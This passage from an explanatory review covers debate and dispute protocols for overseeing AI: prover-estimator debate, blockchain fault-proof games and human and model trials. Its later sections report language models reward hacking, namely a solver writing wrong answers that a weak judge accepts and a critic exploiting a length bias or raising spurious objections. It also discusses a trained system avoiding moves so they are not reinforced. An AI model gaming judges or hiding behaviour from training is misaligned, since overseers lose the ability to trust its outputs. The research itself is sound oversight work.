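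These figures come from an upper bound, so they do not show that the protocol is impractical. A much smaller estimator may do just as well. In the dispute about RSA-2048, for example, giving the two claims an even chance takes hardly any computation. The hidden constant could also make the figures larger or smaller. If q, ρ, d and η stay fixed, the bound grows only in proportion to n, and it does not depend on how many weights the prover's neural network has. But for trees of this size, the theorem gives no reason to expect the estimator to do less work than someone who checks every leaf. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether any of the factors can be removed.

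Stability can reduce the number of debates needed for training. A challenger who chooses subclaims at random finds a lone error in a tree with q subclaims per split once in q<sup>d</sup> debates on average. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> debates before the rewards noticeably favour honesty. That is 64 debates instead of 4,096 for the majorities of 16, but 1,024 with either method for the halves.

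### The same result without probabilities

In October 2026, the three correctors and Brown-Cohen published a protocol that handles the same arguments and has no estimates. It is the main subject of the paper by Li and colleagues:

1. The claimant splits the claim and says which of the subclaims are true. These answers must lead to the claimed answer under the agreed rule.
2. The challenger calculates ρ for this step. If it is above an agreed limit, the claimant loses.
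3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, and the dispute continues there. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim.

The challenger gives more weight to subclaims that affect the result more. In the example with 600 papers, it picks at random, with equal probability, one of the 400 that the claimant says support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 100 of these 400 answers must be wrong, so the challenger finds a wrong one with probability at least 1/4. In general, it finds a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so a false top answer fails with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

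For three levels of majorities of 16 with ρ = 4, the probability of catching a false answer in one run is 1/64. About 190 runs give a 95 percent chance of catching it, compared with 4,096 checks to cover all the leaves. For 1,024 steps split into halves, the probability per run is 1/1,024, the same as with coin tosses.

The challenger needs only the rule for combining the subclaims, not their truth values, so an ordinary program could take its place if the rule is simple enough to analyse. The judge can rely on random checks for the same reason it can with robust computations.

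The guarantees are also stronger. They hold for every question rather than on average. Honesty is also each party's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose the only way to learn what people think is to ask them, no two leaves contain the same question, and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then a challenger and judge who together give the right verdict with probability 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup> questions. For 1,024 steps split repeatedly into halves and 99 percent reliability, the minimum is 1,004 questions.

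The bound counts the challenger's questions as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge asks only one question, but the challenger has to work through the whole tree to know which one. To get below ρ<sup>d</sup>, a protocol would have to use knowledge of how people judge or of what the claimant cannot compute.

### True arguments that fail

Stability excludes every argument that fails if one of many steps is wrong. A contract with 1,024 passages, all of which must be correct, has ρ = 1,024 if the prover presents them in one step. If the prover repeatedly splits them in half instead, ρ is 2 at each of ten levels, and the product is again 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Long mathematical proofs have the same structure.

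Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope it is possible to separate such arguments from the rest. Debaters could write the mathematical parts as proofs that the program Lean can check, and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. Researchers who combine the results of many studies already test for a kind of stability by leaving out one study at a time and seeing how much the conclusion changes.

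In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) suggest making an unstable argument stable by supporting each basic claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking the majority. For example, a programmer might use several tests to support the claim that some code works. The estimator may doubt that any one test shows this, but it can hardly doubt all of them if they check different things.

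The protocol does not verify that the evidence is independent. If 20 tests share the same mistaken assumption, they may all be wrong together, and the argument only looks stable. A false claim could then pass, so this affects safety as well as usefulness. UK AISI points out that human judges' biases are also correlated, so asking more people does not necessarily add independent evidence.

The prover must also be able to answer the subclaims it poses. In the discussion below the 2025 article, Irving explains that the stability condition would otherwise be easy to satisfy. The prover could produce any amount of supporting evidence by blending the original questions, as in the sum-check protocol, but that evidence would consist of questions nobody can answer.

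Beth Barnes wrote in the same discussion that the protocol does not solve the examples from the 2020 work on obfuscated arguments, where the difficulty was to exclude such arguments without also excluding honest ones that are long and fragile. For example, the proof that a primality test works is fragile, but debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct. A rule based only on stability treats this proof the same way as the factoring argument.

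How many useful arguments remain is an open question. UK AISI expects most real ones to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might begin by restating a vague question more precisely. If it misunderstands the question, no later evidence will help.

### What training would have to achieve

The theorem's guarantees apply to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover first settles on a strategy and the estimator then chooses the best response to it. The proof of soundness constructs the estimator from a fixed prover, so a prover that changes before the estimator has adapted could gain by lying for a while. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

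Training also has to come very close to the equilibrium. Suppose honest, stable arguments exist for almost all questions, and neither party could increase its average payoff by more than ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. Then the prover is wrong on a fraction of less than 5ε of the questions. For three levels with ρ = 4 and ε = 1 percent, each party must be within 1/25,600 of its best average payoff, although the final verdict alone can change the payoff by as much as 1.

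The estimator must know roughly what the prover knows. A reader asked what would happen if the prover could see a flaw the estimator could not. Irving replied that the setting assumes two similar models, and that the estimator should have access to the prover's thoughts or the same context. A much stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator cannot defend against.

Another reader raised a different problem, which would arise if people always rated cheerful claims as too likely and gloomy ones as too unlikely. The prover could then choose subclaims for which people's answers contradict each other. The estimator would have to contradict itself or the judge, and would lose either way. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem and that it would remain even if people judged the whole tree.

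### How a safety case would use the protocol

The AI research agent in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues runs in a data centre with no outside connection. It works on a question for about 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. To argue that the agent is safe, the developer would have to establish four claims:

- Training has brought the system close to its best possible play in the debate game.
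- A system that plays this way is right in all but a small fraction of cases.
- This fraction stays small during use, because the developers continue to debate the system's work and train it on the results.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with the few errors that remain.

The first two claims rely on prover-estimator debate. For the first, the developer needs a proof that an estimator with only polynomially more computing power than the prover can reach the equilibrium. The developer also needs evidence that the system did not avoid some moves during training to keep them from being reinforced. Nobody yet knows how to obtain that evidence reliably.

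For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation that writes out every argument and counterargument and has people judge every path. It would be far too large to run, but they assume that its answers would mostly be true. The debate would have to reach the same answers, with only small errors in the probabilities that don't change the results. The safety case needs stability for this step, but the sketch only leaves a placeholder for the evidence. Buhl and colleagues also note that the protocol lacks cross-examination, so a prover could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims.

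Buhl and colleagues argue that instability makes the system less useful but not less safe, because the protocol would give no answer to unstable questions. UK AISI writes more cautiously that the debate could output anything when it cannot settle a question correctly. The theorem supports the cautious reading. It shows that a prover who gives false answers earns almost nothing. But a truthful prover without a stable argument may also earn almost nothing, and then the reward gives it no reason to be truthful. The developer would notice that the prover's average payoff is too low, but could not tell from this which answers are false.

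### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models under a simplified version of the protocol. The prover and the estimator both started as a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and they debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every iteration and the prover only in every fifth, following the recommended order.

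Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and it behaved much like the untrained model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50 percent even though it was given the passage.

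Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not ensure that models can learn to reach that equilibrium. Their result supports this for small models and short training runs. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts among its likely causes. The estimator even had an advantage it would not have in the real protocol, because the judge models labelled the subclaims during training.

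The experiment does not test whether honesty wins at equilibrium, because the models never came near one. It also does not test the protocol's main purpose, which is to stop a prover from profiting from deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou used no arguments with such flaws, so it remains unknown whether a trained estimator can do this.

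## Making sure that errors are disputed in running systems

A dispute can expose a false answer only if somebody checks the answer and objects in time. Systems that settle disputes over outsourced computation can't take this for granted, because they are often open to anonymous strangers, who take part to earn money and may have more to gain by cheating or doing nothing.

### A result stands unless someone objects

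Ethereum can check only small computations, so services called *rollups* process transactions elsewhere and post the results to it. In an *optimistic* rollup, a result stands unless somebody challenges it before a deadline. A challenge starts a descent, and a program on Ethereum checks the last step. In *BoLD*, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) describe how the rollup Arbitrum has arranged this since 2020:

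1. The claimant posts a result together with a deposit.
2. Anyone who computes a different result can post that, with a deposit of their own, until a deadline. The two parties can then challenge each other.
3. They take turns, as in the midpoint descent. Each has a clock like a chess player's, which runs only while it is that party's turn. A party whose clock runs out loses, even if its result is right.
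4. The program checks the last step. The loser forfeits its deposit, and an honest winner eventually gets its own back.

Without the clocks, a cheating claimant could stall forever by withholding the next midpoint. But a short clock would endanger honest parties, because an attacker may be able to keep their messages off the ledger for a while. Alvarez and colleagues allow about a week for such blocking, plus the several hours an honest party needs for all its moves. Each clock starts with this total, which they call the *challenge period*. A dispute can last two challenge periods if the cheater uses up its own clock and also blocks the honest party for a week. Teutsch and Reitwießner assumed for Truebit that nobody can block individual messages, and they acknowledge that the system might accept false results if someone could block challenges.

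Bitcoin can't run a program that supervises a dispute, so in Lerner and colleagues' system the two parties lock up their deposits and sign a set of possible transactions in advance. Each challenge includes a payment that the challenger can collect if the other party doesn't reply by the deadline.

A deposit has to be large compared with what someone could gain by forfeiting it. Teutsch and Reitwießner give an example in which a payment of 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, depends on a result for which the claimant has deposited only 10. The person who stands to lose the 1,000 could pose as the claimant and submit a false result just to delay the payment.

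### Why checkers stop checking

If checking a result costs $1 and a checker earns $100 for exposing a false one, checking is profitable only when more than one result in 100 is false. If diligent checkers deter cheating, they soon have nothing to find and stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again.

Cryptocurrencies have a related problem, the *verifier's dilemma*. The miners who maintain the ledger compete to add the next entries and are also supposed to check one another's entries, but checking takes time and earns them nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame this dilemma for the split in Bitcoin's ledger on 4 July 2015, which temporarily disrupted the network.

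Paying for every check would not help, since a checker could take the money and approve everything. Truebit therefore plants errors for checkers to find, on average in one task out of 1,000:

1. The claimant commits to a secret random number before taking on the task. It then computes the result and posts the hashes of a correct and an incorrect answer.
2. The secret number and the hash of Ethereum's next block together determine which answer the claimant must present. At this point, only the claimant knows whether the error is planted.
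3. Checkers decide whether to object.
4. The claimant reveals the secret number. If the error was planted, the checkers who objected win a jackpot, and the claimant reveals the correct answer so that the customer still gets it.

If a check costs $1, a checker who never has to share needs a jackpot of at least $1,000 to break even. Truebit pays each objector less as more people object, so that no one gains by collecting the jackpot under several names. If there are k objections to a jackpot of J, each objector receives J/2<sup>k−1</sup>. Someone who objects under two names gets J/2 for each, which adds up to the same J they would get under one name. With three names, they get a total of 3J/4.

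This rule also gives saboteurs a way to drive checkers away so that a false result can be accepted later. A saboteur can find a planted error and object to it 100 times, which shrinks the jackpot to almost nothing. Other checkers may then leave because they can no longer count on being paid. Teutsch and Reitwießner recommend that checkers ignore such incidents, choose tasks at random, and stay as long as the fees can support the current number of checkers. With an average of five honest checkers per task, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one examines a given task.

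Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 500 to 5,000 percent of the task's cost for this protection, so a $100 computation would cost between $600 and $5,100. *Outsourcing Computation* adds that even then, rational participants would sometimes skip the work and report a random answer.

The paper proposes the *Minimal Refereed Mechanism*, in which the customer gives the same task to two parties and plants no errors. If the parties submit the same result, each receives its costs plus a small profit. If their results differ, the parties enter a dispute, and the winner receives a much larger payment while the loser gets nothing.

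Suppose the work costs each party $100, a dispute costs at most $1 more, and the profit is $10. The paper's formulas then give the following payments:

- If the results match, each party receives $100 + $10 = $110.
- If they differ, the winner receives 2 · ($100 + $1) + 2 · $10 = $222.

Two lazy parties could agree to submit the same invented answer and collect $110 each without doing any work. But either could secretly compute the right answer, win the dispute and keep at least $222 − $101 = $121, so neither can trust the other to stick to the agreement. *Outsourcing Computation* proves that, with suitable payments, both parties submit the correct result in every equilibrium. The customer then only has to compare two answers.

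The proof assumes that the parties cannot make binding agreements with each other. If they could agree that a traitor owes the other $50, betrayal would earn only $71 and the conspiracy would hold. Programs on Ethereum can enforce such agreements automatically, and a single owner who secretly controls both parties doesn't need an agreement.

A system can also pay for random audits and rely on penalties. According to *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), an audit deters cheating only if

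a · p · F > g,

where a is the probability of an audit, p the probability that the audit detects the cheating, F the penalty and g the gain from cheating. In one of its examples, which concerns a language model with 70 billion parameters, p is 3/161. The penalty must then be at least 54 times the gain if the system audits every piece of work, and 537 times if it audits one in ten. An anonymous cheater can simply disappear, so the deposit has to cover the whole penalty.

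### Many false claimants

An honest party that checks everything can still run out of time or money if an attacker takes part under many identities. In Arbitrum's original protocol, each party could be in only one dispute at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attack in which one of the attacker's identities backs a false result and all the others back the true one. The identity backing the false result first disputes the attacker's other identities, which lose on purpose and as slowly as possible. With N identities, the attacker can delay the outcome by about 2N challenge periods, at the cost of N deposits. With eight identities, the delay is almost four months. As of April 2024, Arbitrum therefore let only an approved group of just over ten well-known parties take part.

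If all disputes run at the same time, the delay is short, but every honest party has to dispute the claim of every false claimant. With five honest parties and eight false claimants, there are 40 disputes, and each honest party needs its own deposit.

Nehab and Teixeira's tournament and BoLD both use computation hashes to reduce this burden. Any honest party can defend a claim that has the correct hash, so the honest side needs to post the correct result only once.

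In Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, claims are matched in pairs and each round eliminates half of them. The correct claim must win four matches to defeat eight false claims, and 20 to defeat a million. BoLD runs all disputes at once. Every claim, including the smaller claims produced by splitting, has a timer that runs only while no rival claim contradicts it. The program on Ethereum combines these timers to determine the winner.

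| Arrangement | Longest delay, in challenge periods | With N = 8 | Work for the honest side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dispute at a time per party | about 2N | 16 | N disputes |
| All disputes at once | 2 | 2 | N disputes for each honest party |
| Tournament | 1 + log<sub>2</sub>(1 + N), rounded up | 5 | grows with log N |
| BoLD | 2 | 2 | grows with N |

N is the number of identities the attacker uses. These delays come from Alvarez and colleagues, who themselves added the clocks and the blocked messages to the tournament. Nearly all of the delay is spent waiting. The test tournament with 301 machines took only 128 minutes, but nobody in it tried to run down a clock. Against 300 opponents who run down their clocks, a tournament takes nine rounds and therefore at least nine weeks.

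The delay grows further if the parties commit in stages to reduce hashing. In a tournament, a single match over widely spaced states can then start a new tournament over the steps between two of them. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claimants could prolong a two-stage tournament to 16 weeks, and four could prolong a three-stage one to 27 weeks. Either attack would cost fewer than 80 deposits. The figures come from a comparison of BoLD with a rival, and they rest on Alvarez and colleagues' own version of the staged tournament, because Nehab and Teixeira gave too few details to analyse theirs.

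BoLD takes at most two challenge periods regardless of the number of stages. In exchange, an attacker can force the honest side to spend money in proportion to what the attacker spends. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can make the attacker spend ten times as much as the honest side. An attacker with $10 million could then force the honest side to raise $1 million. The honest side eventually gets this money back, but must have it available up front.

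BoLD also assumes that at least one honest party takes part. It can repay that party from cheaters' deposits, but if nobody cheats, the money for the party's work has to come from elsewhere. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider it unrealistic to expect anyone to check a large public system without pay. BoLD's time limit matters only once somebody objects, so a large public system still needs a way to pay its checkers.

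### When honest machines disagree

A customer who rents computing power to train or run a neural network can't easily tell whether the provider has secretly used a smaller model. Comparing the traces of two providers would reveal it, except that honest machines may also produce different numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and different GPUs may add them in a different order. With 32-bit numbers, this can change the result:

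- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the GPU rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) solves this by making every GPU perform order-sensitive operations in the same order, so that honest providers get identical results, bit for bit. When two providers disagree about a training run, the judge finds the training step where they diverged, then the first differing operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and carries out only that operation. If the providers save 20 intermediate states at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6 percent of the training during a dispute. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing these states takes a few hundred gigabytes.

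The fixed order slows the GPUs down. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer Llama models took than with standard software:

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two providers must do the work, so training the small model on the A100 takes about 3.3 times as much computing as a single ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs would take at least 10,000 times as much. But the method supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while developers usually train large models on many GPUs at once. If all the providers are dishonest, the judge still accepts one of their results. Arun and colleagues also leave open how to pay providers for taking part in disputes.

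In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) accept small differences instead of removing them. They ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much the results of each operation varied, and set that operation's tolerance to three times the largest variation. During the descent, the challenger repeatedly picks the first part of the computation in which the claimant's numbers fall outside the tolerance.

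Once a dispute has narrowed to one operation, checking the result against a mathematical limit on rounding errors can reveal a large deviation. If the deviation is smaller, a committee repeats the operation and decides by majority whether the result is within the measured tolerance. The settings this requires slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 0.3 percent. In a dispute, the challenger had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once.

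As with the stated probabilities, a cheater could try to change the model's answer by shifting many numbers, each within its tolerance. Yao and colleagues tried this on three models, with 1,250 target answers, and never succeeded under the measured tolerances. Under the mathematical limits alone, up to 2.4 percent of the attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded, which is why their system needs the committee. In tests on 1,000 inputs, no honest run triggered a dispute. These results are encouraging, but unlike the Lipschitz condition, they don't guarantee that a cleverer attack would fail.

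When two words are almost equally likely, small differences can also lead two honest machines running the same language model to choose different words and then produce different texts. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a rule for such near-ties in advance. Their system also needs new measurements for new hardware, a committee with an honest majority, and challengers who can run the model themselves.

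*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) settles disputes without a descent. It prescribes the type of GPU and the exact software so that honest outputs are identical. If someone challenges an output, a committee tries to reproduce it, and the output stands if at least two thirds of the members succeed. This avoids the back-and-forth of a descent, but every member has to repeat the full computation, and the verdict is reliable only if honest owners hold at least two thirds of the committee's deposits. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) also requires identical outputs, but narrows the dispute to one layer of the network and then to one matrix multiplication.

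All of these systems establish only whether the provider ran the agreed program on the agreed input. A false statement from a language model would pass every check if the provider ran the model correctly.

### Disputes over human judgements

*Evidence Markets* (2026) applies deposits and deadlines to questions that no fixed program can settle. In its design for prediction markets, a language model rules on each piece of evidence that traders submit. Traders then have a limited time to bid deposits for the right to dispute the ruling, and the winner must submit a written counter-argument. A trader who knows that the model made a mistake can expect to profit from a dispute, but an uninformed trader can't. According to the paper, the model remains a central point of failure.

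If the judge makes mistakes, deposits can also discourage honest challengers. Suppose a successful objection earns $100 and an unsuccessful one costs a deposit of $1,000. If the judge rejects 2 percent of valid objections, an honest challenger gains 0.98 · $100 − 0.02 · $1,000 = $78 on average. If the judge rejects 10 percent, the challenger loses $10 on average and would do better to stay silent. Lowering the deposit would make honest objections worthwhile again, but it would also make frivolous ones cheaper.

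Planted errors can motivate people as well. A law firm could insert a faulty clause into one contract in 100 and reward the reviewer who finds it. In Truebit, checkers see only the hash of an answer, so they can't recognise a planted error without doing the computation. But a contract reviewer reads the clause itself, so they might learn to spot the firm's planted mistakes while missing the subtler ones that real drafters make.

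The defences against many false claimants are harder to transfer. The tournament and BoLD both rely on a computation having only one correct history, which lets honest parties defend each other's claims. But two honest experts may reach the same conclusion by different arguments, and they may be unable to defend each other's. If an attacker submits 300 false arguments, someone may have to answer each one separately.

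Deadlines also work less well in disputes over arguments. Anyone who has run a program once can estimate how long a second run will take, so a rollup's designers can set a deadline that gives every honest party enough time. But nobody can predict how long it will take to find the flaw in an argument, and if the argument is obfuscated, no practical deadline would be long enough.

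## Trials with people and language models

Few experiments have made people or language models follow a disagreement down to one checkable point. Barnes and colleagues tried this with people in 2019 and kept finding new ways for it to fail. Guan and Hou tried it with language models in 2026, but the models did not learn to play the game. Most other experiments test *open debate*, in which the parties argue freely and the judge weighs the whole exchange. In the latest of these, a critic could help a weaker judge, mainly when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

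### Six pixels of a digit

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels. Two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge saw only the non-black pixels that they took turns revealing, four or six in total depending on the version. The honest program won if the judge then rated the true digit as more likely than the false one.

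| Pixels shown | Judge is right with random pixels | Honest side wins if the liar can switch digits | Honest side wins if the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns show the value of making the liar commit to a claim. In the last column, the programs played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar won the image if it won any of those games. The honest side still did much better than when the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed.

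Most of the successful lies were that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this, because an honest party could have refuted an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the game let players reveal only non-black pixels.

The programs chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the results approximate what very strong players could achieve. They don't show how much the opponent contributed, because the comparison was with random pixels rather than pixels chosen by one player alone. The judge also weighs the evidence from all the pixels together, so the game doesn't involve following one path down a tree of claims.

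Irving and colleagues also played an informal game that comes closer to a descent. Two players see a photo of a cat or a dog that a third person, the judge, cannot see. The two players can say anything, true or false, but each can reveal only one pixel. In their example, the honest player says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The players continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player reveals.

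One pixel is enough because a player who hears a false claim about a pixel can reveal that pixel and win. A player who lets the claim pass in effect accepts it. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player tended to win, even though they usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions to give the liar time to invent details. They left a formal experiment to future work.

### Physics puzzles in 250 characters

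Barnes and colleagues wanted to know whether non-experts could get correct answers from experts who might be lying. They used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide.

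At first, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. Barnes and colleagues planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their verdicts with those of people who had read nothing or only one side's explanation, but the workers tended to rush. The team then found smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Even these judges did not reliably find the truth.

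The main problem was that the dishonest debater could avoid committing to a clear position. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had a varying density. The dishonest side pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a question of its own. The judge struggled to keep track of which questions were still unanswered. Debaters often repeated their most convincing point instead of examining the step they disagreed about. A dishonest debater could also divide the problem misleadingly and then make only true statements within that division.

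Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced rules that force a descent:

1. Both debaters state their position and support it with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total.
2. Each may object to the other's claims or to the way they fit together, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument. Conceded objections become part of that argument.
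4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the final disagreement. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

In the debate about primes, the dispute was first over how many primes there are up to 20, then how many there are up to 10, and finally how many there are between 5 and 10. The judge had to settle only the last question.

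For step 4, Barnes and colleagues assume the worst case and let the dishonest debater choose the objection. This is harder for the honest side than the descents in earlier sections, where an honest challenger picks the path, because the honest debater must be able to win every disagreement it has not conceded.

The new rules made ambiguous wording a more serious problem, which led to cross-examination. Another failure appeared in a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. Barnes, who played both sides, believed that without friction the water had to go equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error, so the honest side had no step to dispute.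 This problem led to the argument trees of 2020.

Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the final rules. They tested the rules mostly among themselves and with contractors, planning larger trials once the rules stopped failing easily. Their work therefore shows several ways a descent between people can go wrong but doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Quotes from a story the judge has not read

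In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) returned to open debate with better debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were on New York University's debate team. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the debaters could read. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the judge knew were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

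The trial compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, chosen at random so that it is wrong half the time. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as each debater. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their setting leaves little room for such arguments, because both debaters could search the whole story for the passage that refuted a false claim. Nobody can search the possible factors of RSA-2048 in the same way. Still, the honest debaters had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 percent of the wrong verdicts. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped too early, after one round or right after changing sides.

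Debate was no better than consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater. A later experiment at Anthropic, which also used science fiction stories, had more success with models trained to be persuasive. Quanta Magazine reported that the models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time with debate and 54 percent without it.

These judges lacked the text, so part of the benefit may have come from reading quotes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review from Google DeepMind, similarly reports that debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak model the question directly when no information was hidden from it. A descent, however, is meant for a judge who can examine any step but does not know which one to look at.

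### Critics for a judge who can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics in that situation. One language model proposes a solution, and a copy of it acts as the critic, agreeing or disagreeing. A weaker model sees the task, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

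The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debaters (tasks solved alone) | Judge (tasks solved alone) | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
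| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

Where critics helped, they mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. They often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. This resembles a descent with a single move, because the judge can trace the program on that one input instead of considering every possible input.

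In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less after a critic had spoken and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. A judge who did this in a descent would simply adopt the challenger's opinion of the last step. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added a mathematics test and concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

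Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is only weak evidence about later rounds of a descent, because each of those rounds has to narrow the dispute, and no rule in these debates required a rebuttal to do that.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model saw the problem, the solution and the criticism, and judged eight times whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

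Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, a problem known as *reward hacking*. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without known answers could not tell when to stop training.

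The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for explanation. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

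The procedure in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) is closer to a dispute about one step. A language model examines a proof and may report a gap in a step only if the proof depends on that step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. Each report must reject the proof for a local reason that an independent validator can check. As in the protocols with a full transcript, the challenger searches everything and then points to one place, but here no claimant defends the step.

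### People as judges of language models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested open debate with 507 people in five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater wrote three contributions of at most 100 words. Participants chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate, and roughly half started with a false belief about the general topic.

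*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate but did not change significantly with a single advocate (51.3 to 48.8 percent). Debate thus corrected some false beliefs, but accuracy was still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

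The debaters in this experiment and in Liu and colleagues' experiment on rhetoric had to defend their assigned statements to the end. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares this rule with one that lets either side change its answer, so the two may agree before the judge reads the transcript. A descent also relies on concessions, but if both sides agree on a false answer, the judge has no dispute to follow.

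### What a test of the descent would need

None of these trials compared the verdict of a descent with a check of every step in the same tree. The mathematics and programming experiments come closest, since their researchers could verify answers automatically. But they verified only the final answer, which can be right even if a step behind it is wrong.

Guan and Hou describe a more direct test, in which a challenger picks which subclaim to dispute and a judge model decides the last disputed subclaim. They planned to compare it with prover-estimator debate but report no results for it.

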